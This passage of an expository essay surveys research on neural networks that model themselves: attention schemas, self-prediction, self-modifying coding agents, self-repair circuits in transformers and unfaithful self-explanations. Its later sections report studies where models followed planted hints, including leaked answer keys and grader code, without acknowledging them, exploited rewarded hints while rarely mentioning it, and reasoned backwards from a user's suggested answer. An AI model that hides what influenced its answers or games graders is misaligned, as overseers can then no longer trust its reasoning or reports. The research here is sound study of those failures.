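A model of its own attention might also help a system deal with other agents. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, tried several ways of building an attention schema into agents that learn together. In their preliminary results, the agents that performed best used the schema as an internal controller that carried information from one step to the next.

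This could work for two reasons. Practice at modelling itself may make an agent better at modelling others, or it may change the agent so that others find it easier to model. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained networks to classify pictures, for example as golf balls or garbage trucks. Some of the networks also had to predict their own attention, and this task counted for 5% of their training objective. Attention here means the scores that determine how much each patch of the picture influences the others.

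Farrell and colleagues then recorded attention patterns from one network, the sender, and shuffled half of them. They froze most of the weights in a second network, the receiver, and trained it on 1,314 labelled examples to tell the intact patterns from the shuffled ones. The results supported both explanations. Receivers were more accurate if they had learned to predict their own attention, and the task was easier if the sender had learned to predict its own. The schema also helped pairs of agents that had to predict each other while painting a scene together. It made no comparable difference on tasks unrelated to attention, so the networks' extra size does not explain the gain.

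The finding about senders is harder to interpret. Only networks with a schema pass their attention through a stage that strengthens some scores and suppresses others, and Farrell and colleagues recorded those networks' attention after that stage. This stage alone could produce patterns in which shuffling is easier to spot, whether or not modelling itself has made the network more predictable.

### Networks that predict their own activations

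There is some independent evidence that self-modelling changes the system being modelled. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave ordinary classifiers the extra job of predicting their own activations. (Ziman (2025), a co-author, lists a later version as in press at *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*.) The network has additional outputs for these predictions, and training minimises a combined loss:

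loss = classification error + k‖Wa + b − a‖²

Here a is the list of activations in a chosen layer, Wa + b is the network's prediction of that list, and k sets how much the prediction counts. A network can reduce the second term by predicting its activations better or by making them easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected it to do both.

The experiments covered three kinds of network, with ten runs of each variant. One recognised handwritten digits, one recognised objects in small photographs, and one judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The first measure of complexity was the spread of the weights in the final layer, since a network with many weights near zero is usually simpler. The second was the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters effectively matter from how the network's error changes when its weights move slightly away from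 their trained values.

Both measures fell in all three tasks when the network had to predict itself. They usually fell further as k increased, although the spread of weights did not narrow steadily for the photographs. Self-prediction usually left accuracy unchanged or lowered it slightly, but it improved accuracy a little on the film reviews, with the largest gain at the highest k.

The evidence from the threshold is less reliable than the evidence from the weights. Nobody can calculate the threshold exactly for networks like these, so Premakumar and colleagues estimated it by random sampling, with settings they chose partly by looking at the resulting curves. The threshold describes a network around a point where training has settled. They report that some networks with a heavy emphasis on self-prediction had not reached such a point, and the effect should be strongest in these networks.

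Many training methods, known as regularisation, make networks simpler without using a self-model. The most common is weight decay, which adds a penalty of λ‖W‖² to the loss. Its gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, is 2λW, so it pulls every weight towards zero whatever the data. *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post about the experiments, shows that the effect of self-prediction does depend on the data. If b is zero and E stands for W − I, where I is the matrix that copies its input unchanged, the gradient for W is 2Eaaᵀ, which depends on the activations a and how they vary together.

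A reader's comment under *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* suggested that a network could predict that every activation is zero and then learn to make its activations small. This would be an indirect form of activation regularisation, which penalises large activations.

A network can lower the penalty for mispredicting its own activations without gaining any useful knowledge of itself. Suppose a layer has a single unit with an activation of 4, and the network predicts that activation by multiplying it by a weight W of one half. The prediction is 2 and the penalty is (2 − 4)² = 4. If training shrinks the activation to 2, the prediction becomes 1 and the penalty falls to 1. If training instead raises W to 1, the prediction equals the activation and the penalty falls to 0.

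The researchers replied that the network does not settle on copying, because W stays measurably different from I throughout training. This does not quite rule out copying. If a unit in the layer is always at zero, the weights leading from it have no effect on the prediction, so training never corrects them. W can then differ from I even though the network copies every activation perfectly. The researchers agreed that the self-prediction penalty resembles activation regularisation, but argued that its dynamics are more complex because it also depends on how the activations vary together. They said they would compare the two. Without that comparison, the experiments establish that the extra task simplifies small networks, but they leave open whether self-modelling causes the simplification.

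*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) sets a task that copying cannot solve, in which a network must predict how an intervention on its own structure would change what it does. In the toy network that outputs the larger of two numbers, for example, this would mean predicting the effect of zeroing unit B. The network learns from the results of real interventions, much as the Cornell robot learned from its own movements. Such a network has a self-model in the full sense of the term, but it could learn to predict how a change affects its function without representing how unit B does its arithmetic.

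### Systems that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, is a program that can rewrite its own code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it as the first concept of a fully self-referential problem solver. The machine makes a change only when it has proved that the change will increase its expected utility, meaning its average future reward. It cannot prove anything about its code without a formal description of that code, so it has explicit knowledge of its own mechanism.

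The two sorting programs show what such a proof involves. Suppose a machine sorts lists of four different numbers with bubble sort, every order is equally likely, and it loses a point for each comparison. Bubble sort makes three comparisons in each pass. It can stop after one pass only if the list is already in order, so it needs at least six comparisons for the other 23 of the 24 possible orders. Merge sort never needs more than five. The machine can therefore prove that merge sort is better on average and replace its code without first running the new version.

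Few useful changes to real software are as easy to analyse. Some may be impossible to prove useful, because the logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must skip any improvement it cannot prove beneficial. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, the idea could not feasibly be implemented until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the best-known of the new systems dropped the requirement for proof.

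The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software, and has the agent edit its own code. In each round, the system selects parent agents from an archive, has them produce modified versions of themselves, and tests the results. It adds promising versions to the archive and discards the rest. Because the archive keeps older versions, a later round can build on one of them if the newest ones don't lead to improvements.

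The agent edits only its own code, the human-readable program that directs the language model and gives it tools. It cannot change the procedure that maintains the archive and selects the parents, and *Darwin Godel Machine* leaves changes to that procedure for future work. It also cannot change the language model's weights, whose workings nobody understands well.

*Darwin Godel Machine* describes a system that also needs much less self-knowledge than a Gödel machine. It defines self-improvement as a coding task, so the agent can treat its own code like any other program. Even if the agent misunderstands why the old version failed, the test will still show whether the new version scores higher. However, the evidence covers only the cases in the test. On a list of four numbers that is already sorted, bubble sort makes three comparisons and merge sort makes four. A system that tested itself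 only on sorted lists would keep bubble sort, which is the wrong choice for almost every other list.

Later systems can modify more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* names two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit their own self-modification procedure, and reports that this improved performance on several kinds of task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a software problem. The same survey covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which still evolves a family of agents but guides the search by how productive each agent's whole line of descendants is. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be worth developing if its descendants do well. The machine uses past results to predict how a system will change, without proving anything about the code.

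## How parts of a network adjust to one another without describing themselves

Robots and attention-schema agents have self-models because engineers built them in or set tasks that required them. Language models mostly learn to predict text, yet researchers have repeatedly found components in them that adjust to what other components have done. Training can produce this adjustment without giving the network any description of its parts.

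### What the training signal asks for

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes as that weight rises. The calculation uses all the network's weights and activations, but the procedure never gives the network those numbers to describe. A base model's error depends only on the probability it gave to the actual next token.

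A network with two parts shows what can follow. The writer multiplies the input by a weight w. The corrector reads the writer's output and multiplies it by a weight c. The network adds the two results, as a transformer's layers add theirs to the residual stream:

output = w × input + c × (w × input)

Suppose the input is 1, the right answer is 6, and training starts from w = 10 and c = 0. The output is 10, which is 4 too high, so the squared error is 16. The gradient for w is 2 × 4 × (1 + c) = 8, and the gradient for c is 2 × 4 × w = 80. With a step size of 0.005, one update almost removes the error.

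| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's weight w | 10 | 9.96 |
| Corrector's weight c | 0 | −0.4 |
| Output | 10 | 5.976 |
| Squared error | 16 | 0.0006 |

The corrector now cancels 40% of what the writer produces. Its weight moved ten times as far as the writer's because its gradient is proportional to the writer's output. The training procedure therefore used the writer's activation, but the network keeps only the resulting weight, −0.4. The corrector has no record of where its input comes from and would cancel 40% of any other input.

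If a third part computed an accurate description of the corrector but had no connection to the output, changing its weights would not change the error. Their gradient would be zero, so training would never improve the description. Gradient descent can produce a self-representation where one lowers the error, but otherwise the gradient does not push the weights toward one.

The example also shows how a network can seem to repair itself. The writer contributes 9.96 to the output. If a researcher sets that contribution to zero, the corrector's −3.98 also disappears, so the output falls by only 5.98. The network appears to have made up for 40% of the damage, although the corrector's rule has not changed.

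### Self-repair after ablation

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the model's top answer. The second was how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

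For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though the removal could also disrupt later layers. After the loss of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which work within each position, lowered the top answer's logit less than before. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

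This model could cope with losing layers even though it had trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause. Dropout randomly switches off units during training and so teaches a network to cope without them. McGrath and colleagues found the model's ability to cope puzzling, since nobody removes layers from a model in normal use and the ability looks like a waste of parameters. They conjectured that gradient descent itself sometimes breaks components during training.

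In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, while models read ordinary text. Self-repair is the amount of the lost contribution that the rest of the model makes up for. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but even for one head it varied too much between tokens to be described by a simple percentage. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, and the model did better without the head.

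Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than from any circuit. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step known as LayerNorm in many models. Suppose the stream is the vector (8, 6), which has length 10, and the first number counts towards the right answer. The score is 8/10 = 0.8. Removing a head that contributed 3.5 to the first number leaves (4.5, 6), which has length 7.5, so the score falls to 4.5/7.5 = 0.6. If the divisor had stayed at 10, the score would have fallen to 0.45, so the smaller divisor restores 0.15 of the 0.35 that the head supplied.

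Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from a few neurons that behave like the corrector, opposing the head's output and doing so less once that output is removed. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top such neuron made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Rushing and Nanda came to suspect that many instances of self-repair are side effects of putting a model into states that do not occur in training, though they had first assumed that the models were repairing themselves intentionally.

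A deletion can't show whether a component switches on in response to damage or was pushing the other way all along, because it tests only one altered state. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested many. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then turned this signal down in steps, from full strength through neutral to its opposite. A backup that switches on would do nothing at first and then respond. A component with a standing influence would change in proportion, along a line

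contribution = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal, γ is a fixed gain, and "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is neutral.

Of 81 downstream components, 68 followed such a line. The gain was negative for 52 of them, as it is for the corrector, and positive for 16. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair occurs when an opposition already active in the intact model is released. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect here. This need not conflict with the earlier estimate, because reversing a signal, unlike deleting it, doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

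Their experiments cover one true-or-false task and one task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, so the claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes further than the evidence. Backup heads may be an exception. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from a small model, Pythia-410M. Suppression fell almost to zero, as expected from a standing opposition, while backup heads contributed more. But cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so they must depend on something else as well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a practical way to find backups by removing the main heads first and measuring which others then become more important. In 11 of 12 held-out tests, this increase in importance correlated positively with the actual repair.

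### Correction in ordinary running

Components also oppose one another in an intact network. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. In the open model OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training, had appeared by 21%, and grew stronger after that.

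When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and the response was close to linear. The next layer's response therefore depends on what the previous one wrote. However, the next layer receives only the sum of everything earlier layers have written, and Patrawala and colleagues see no clear way for it to identify one layer's contribution and adjust it.

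They prefer a simpler account, in which one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the last part of "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. Consistent with this account, the next layer almost fully reversed some directions in the previous layer's output and strengthened others. They haven't tested the hypothesis directly. If it is right, the correcting layer needs information about the number but not about the layer that produced the candidates.

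### Copy suppression

The best-understood correcting component is an attention head in the eleventh block of GPT-2 Small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) describe in *Copy Suppression*. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a repeat of "love". The head takes in that prediction, attends to the earlier "love", and lowers the logit for "love", which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

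McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this mechanism and found that 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained. They did not explain what determines when the head acts or how strongly. They also found that this head's direct effect is to reduce the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it.

Copy suppression also produces self-repair, because a head that suppresses copying has nothing to suppress once the copying stops. McDougall and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". After they removed the three heads that copy the right name, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which attend more to a name when the heads that normally copy it are gone.

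McDougall and colleagues suggested that such heads might form to restrain naive copying learned earlier. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed a similar suppressing head through the training of three small Pythia models. Early on, the smallest model preferred the right name in only 32% of prompts, because some heads were already copying the repeated name. The head that later became the suppressor gave that name less than 1% of its attention at that point, and 85% a thousand training steps later. Transplanting the mature head's weights into the early models closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to their final performance. The order matches the toy network, where the writer overshoots first and the corrector then learns to cancel the excess. Dahiya and Blondin could not establish why copying comes first.

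Suppression can also do harm. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-3B counts the letters in a word, its last attention heads take about 9% of the probability away from the correct count, and its last feed-forward layer takes another 8%.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons in the final layer change how confident a model is while barely affecting which token it prefers. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues explain how these "entropy neurons" work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). The neurons write large values into directions of the residual stream that the conversion to logits almost ignores. This lengthens the vector, so normalisation divides it by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Doubling the vector's length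 in this way halves the logits to 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%.

One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small responds to repeated text because induction heads drive its activity. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Disabling three of them brought the neuron's activity close to its normal level. When Stolfo and colleagues instead stopped the neuron from rising above its average, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron therefore works as a hedge, raising the loss slightly when the model is right and limiting it when the model is confidently wrong. The researchers found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the effects varied between models, and they studied only two kinds of component.

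Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, confirmed the mechanism by retraining GPT-2 models to divide by a constant instead of by the vector's size. The models predicted text almost as well, but the three main confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium no longer had any effect. The models also became so overconfident that Baroni and colleagues suspect the loss of these neurons' effect was not the only cause. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base and post-trained models differ in confidence even though their confidence neurons are largely the same, so these neurons don't account for every difference in confidence.

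### Whether these circuits amount to a self-model

There is a reasonable case that parts of a network do describe the network's own state. The copy-suppressing head responds to the model's current prediction, which is an internal state, and changes the output. McGrath and colleagues note that late feed-forward layers may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text, because they respond to the model's own computations. These circuits carry information about other components and use it, whereas a probe can establish only a correlation.

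But the information need not be about those components themselves. "The next word is probably *love*" can be read as describing either the text or the model, and the head works the same way on either reading, like the marker in bubble sort. McDougall and colleagues also calculated from the head's weights what it would do if its input were just the vector for a predicted token, not produced by any component. For 96% of the vocabulary, the head attended most to the matching token. This calculation does not rule out a more specific signal, because the head's behaviour in real sentences also depends on other information in the stream that the researchers only partly understand.

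One part of a network can correct another without access to its output. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small network in which a copy-suppressing head runs in parallel with the copying head and cannot read what it produces. Training fitted the two heads' weights to each other. Suppression can also be quite unspecific. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), thousands of components suppress every token in every context, and they suppress a token that narrowly lost about as much as one that was never a serious candidate.

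A self-model must also allow the system to predict its own states, body or behaviour. An engineer could infer from the corrector's −0.4 that the writer overshoots, but the network cannot read that number or use it to answer a different question. The same is true of a fixed gain in a real model, and normalisation is only a division. On present evidence, these circuits belong to the grade of self-regulation without self-description, and are weaker candidates for self-representation than the circuits that signal whether a name is familiar or detect an injected concept.

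## Correct answers with incorrect explanations

Language models can explain their answers, so researchers can compare a model's explanation with the circuits that produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this for a simple addition problem. The model answered correctly but described a different method from the one the researchers found in its circuits.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

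The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the computation in the model's layers. This network used features, which are units that each respond to something people can recognise, such as a number that ends in 6. The researchers traced which features activated which to map the route from question to answer, then checked the map by suppressing groups of features in the original model.

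The map has two parallel paths. One estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path determines the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature that works like one entry in a memorised table, and that feature activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results favour 95, which is only 3 away from 92, while 85, the next closest number that ends in 5, is 7 away.

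When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model confidently answered 98. That answer is still roughly the right size, but it ends in 8, like 9 plus 9, as if the remaining 9 had replaced the 6. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91, so the map is not exact.

The researchers also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9, which is the method schools teach. But when they traced how the model computed 95 in that same conversation, they found the two paths again.

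The model's explanation is partly right, because it does combine the last digits from memory, much as a child does. But when the researchers traced how it reached the answer, they found no carried 1 and no separate addition of the tens. The model doesn't need either, because its estimate of the whole sum already includes what the ones contribute. A carrying step could still be hidden in the part of the computation that the imitation network doesn't reproduce. The researchers traced only the answer, so they inferred where the explanation came from rather than observing it.

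Other language models also add in unfamiliar ways. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes three mid-sized models that represent numbers on a helix and add by a method similar to turning the hands of a clock. On a dial with ten positions, for example, moving 9 places forward from 6 leads to 5. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a similar circular mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, which the model also uses to work out that six months after August is February. Small networks trained from scratch on addition and subtraction do learn circuits for carrying, according to *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024), so the schoolbook explanation would be much closer to the truth for them.

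Anyone who relied on that explanation, and believed that the model carried as schoolchildren do, could misjudge where it will fail. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that language models add with a shortcut that looks only one digit ahead. A model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate any carry from the right. In 445 + 555, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether they carry into the hundreds depends on the ones, which are two places past the hundreds and too far ahead for the shortcut. The shortcut works fairly well for two numbers but fails when there are more, because the carrying becomes more complex.

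### Why the skill and the explanation come apart

Training on sums such as "36 + 59 = 95" strengthens any combination of features that makes the correct digits more probable, whether or not anyone could describe it.

The training text also includes explanations of arithmetic written by people. When a pupil in a story is asked how she got 95, the next words are likely to be about adding the ones and carrying. A model that instead predicted a description of its own two paths would have a larger error, because almost no human text contains such a description. Training on text therefore rewards the schoolbook explanation, in addition to failing to teach the true one.

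Later training as an assistant may not correct this. People who rate a model's answers see only the text, and the schoolbook explanation is clear, familiar and describes a valid way to add 36 and 59. Developers need an independent measure of accuracy to reward accurate self-explanations, and training with such measures has had some success.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The model explained its sum after answering. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in a "chain of thought", and users might expect this text to be a better guide to how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it includes what actually influenced the answer. They usually cannot observe this directly, so they introduce an influence themselves and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

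*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave the first clear demonstration that a model's explanation can omit something that influenced its answer. In one experiment, models were shown example questions whose correct answer was always A. They then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern.

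*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from Anthropic, applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint towards a different option. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata, and code that revealed what the grader would accept. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a further experiment, models rewarded in training for exploiting hints learned to do so, but mentioned it less than 2% of the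 time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 trials. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also varied widely with the kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
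|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken it from the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge counted more things as acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. The judge probably matters a lot. In another replication in 2026, a newer judge found far more acknowledgement in R1's reasoning than an older one did in the same transcripts, and the older judge's figure was close to the original 39%. These percentages are therefore poor measures of how honest a particular model is. There is much better evidence that models leave out some influences, since no model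 showed complete disclosure under either of Young's two judging methods.

A model can also omit information that it has. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of influenced responses mentioned the hint in the reasoning, but only 28.6% did so in the final answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. When the hint appeared only in the reasoning, the model had put the influence into words but left it out of the text meant for the user. In the addition example, by contrast, nothing suggests that the model could have described its two paths.

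The other replication covered thirty models, including much newer ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All of them still followed some wrong hints, though recent Claude models did so less than those in the original study. Every model acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because a model that switches to the right answer may have solved the question on the second attempt without using the hint. When the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint, the gap fell to 19 points. They could read only a summary of the newest closed models' reasoning, so those scores are hard to compare with the others.

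Models that work as agents get much of their information from tools, such as a search through a user's e-mail. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, asked 15 open-weight models for opinions on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and included clues about what the user would prefer to hear. The clues were either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as messages, from which the model had to infer those views. The clues appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

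Gema and colleagues then took the answers that followed the user's preference and counted how often the reasoning included a decision to follow it. For all 15 models, it did so less often when the preference came through a tool or had to be inferred than when it came in a message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points. The 11 models that took a separate test identified the user's side more than 80% of the time, so the models had not simply missed the less obvious signs.

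In all these experiments, researchers planted the influence. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for influences in ordinary use. They edited prompts taken mostly from real conversations and ran the model 30 times on each version. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function that multiplies a random fraction by one number, rounds down, and adds a second number. With 10 and 2, the result is between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 runs. The two numbers were named "max" and "min" in the code. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 runs. Gemma was not writing out its reasoning here, but the researchers used the same procedure to find unfaithful reasoning in models that do, without planting a hint.

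### When the task requires written work

Defenders of written reasoning reply that these tests use cases where the model least needs to reason in writing. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. For longer calculations, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the computation. A hint that names option C can change the answer without any written steps. If the hint were in a cipher that took several steps to decode, the model would probably have to decode it in writing, where a reader could see it.

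Some evidence supports this reply. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, both reporting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. It also cites findings that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Text written at that stage may look like reasoning but can have little effect on the answer.

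Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how much a model's written reasoning constrains its answer. They took correct solutions by a small model, Gemma 2 9B, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The model reached a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time on school mathematics problems, compared with 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of error could explain part of this difference, since only the mathematics problems had altered numbers. But when Jia and Mu also altered numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic, the error carried through to the answer 64.5% of the time.

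The exact rates are less certain than the trend. Two human annotators reclassified 40% of a sample of hard-task cases that a simple rule had counted as following the error. A model trained specifically to reason was also much less likely to follow planted errors, so a low rate can mean either that a model checked the text well or that it ignored the text.

Jia and Mu say that they tested whether the text shapes the answer, not whether it reports the model's internal computation. Text can shape an answer while misreporting how the model reached it. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied this by 5. The tracing showed that it had found 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4. When the researchers suggested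 a different answer, the reasoning led to that answer instead. The written 0.8 was a step towards the final result, but the text misrepresented where it came from. When the problem contained the square root of 0.64, which the model could work out, it calculated the root and reached the same result whatever the user suggested.

A model is likely to disclose an influence, then, when using it takes written work, not merely when the question is hard. In the 2025 Anthropic study, models acknowledged hints less often on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones. This may be because a hint that states the answer lets the model skip the difficult reasoning. The reply is strongest for long plans and calculations that a model cannot do in one pass, and weakest for a bias that can tip the choice between two answers without any written work. It also weakens as models learn to do more without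 writing anything down.

### People who explain what they did not notice

Psychologists have found a similar gap in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when they gave their reasons, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.

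Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often answer such questions from shared ideas about why anyone would make a choice, without examining what happened in their own minds. They cited experiments in which outside observers, given only a description of the situation, guessed the same influences that the participants reported. If participants had privileged access to the causes of their behaviour, their reports should have been better than the guesses. Claude's remark about carrying the one similarly draws on common knowledge of how people do things.

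In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people justify choices they had not made. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenters used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of these swaps. Many described features of the face in their hand, including one man who said he liked earrings although the woman he had chosen wore none. This effect, known as choice blindness, shows that an explanation can seem sincere and specific without being based on the original decision.

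People can perform a skill without knowing how they do it, and attending to how they do it can harm their performance. Sian Beilock and colleagues (2002) had experienced footballers dribble a ball through cones while doing one of two extra tasks. The players were slower when keeping track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball than when listening for a word. Novices showed the opposite pattern, as did the experienced players when they used their weaker foot. According to the explicit monitoring account, attention to individual steps disrupts a routine that normally runs without it. The philosopher Barbara Montero objects that such experiments make experts monitor details they would never choose to monitor, and that experts do think about what they are doing. Her objection limits the claim about harm, but players who dribble faster without tracking each touch evidently do not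 need to track it.

The comparison with people suggests that someone can perform a skill well and still give a wrong account of how it works, without lying. It does not show that skilled people lack self-representations. The footballer's nervous system may well keep a detailed model of where the foot is, much as a robot does, that the footballer cannot describe. The same may be true of language models, in which researchers have begun to separate reportable from automatic processing.

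These studies don't show that people's reports about themselves are generally worthless. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report the thoughts they are attending to while they solve a problem, but that their reports are less reliable when someone asks afterwards why they did something. This resembles the case for written reasoning on hard problems, except that a model's earlier text is a direct input to its later computation, while what people say aloud is only a partial record of a process that mostly continues in the brain.

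Claude's arithmetic differs from practised human skills in two ways. First, people usually learn to drive or play golf by following instructions, so an expert who explains the skill may be recalling a method they once used. Claude's explanation of carrying describes a procedure that people used and wrote about, and there is no sign that the model ever used it for short sums. Second, attention to the steps can slow an experienced footballer down, but a model usually does better on long calculations when it writes the steps out. If Claude wrote out a ten-digit addition column by column, including the carries, its explanation would be true of that written work but still wrong about how the model adds 36 and 59 when it answers at once.

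## The part of a language model's processing that it can report

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it could report the answer but described its method incorrectly. Later work at Anthropic suggests why a model can report an answer but not how it got there. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that newer Claude models can report, control and reason with a small set of their internal patterns, but most of their processing doesn't use this set. They deleted the set to test which abilities depend on it.

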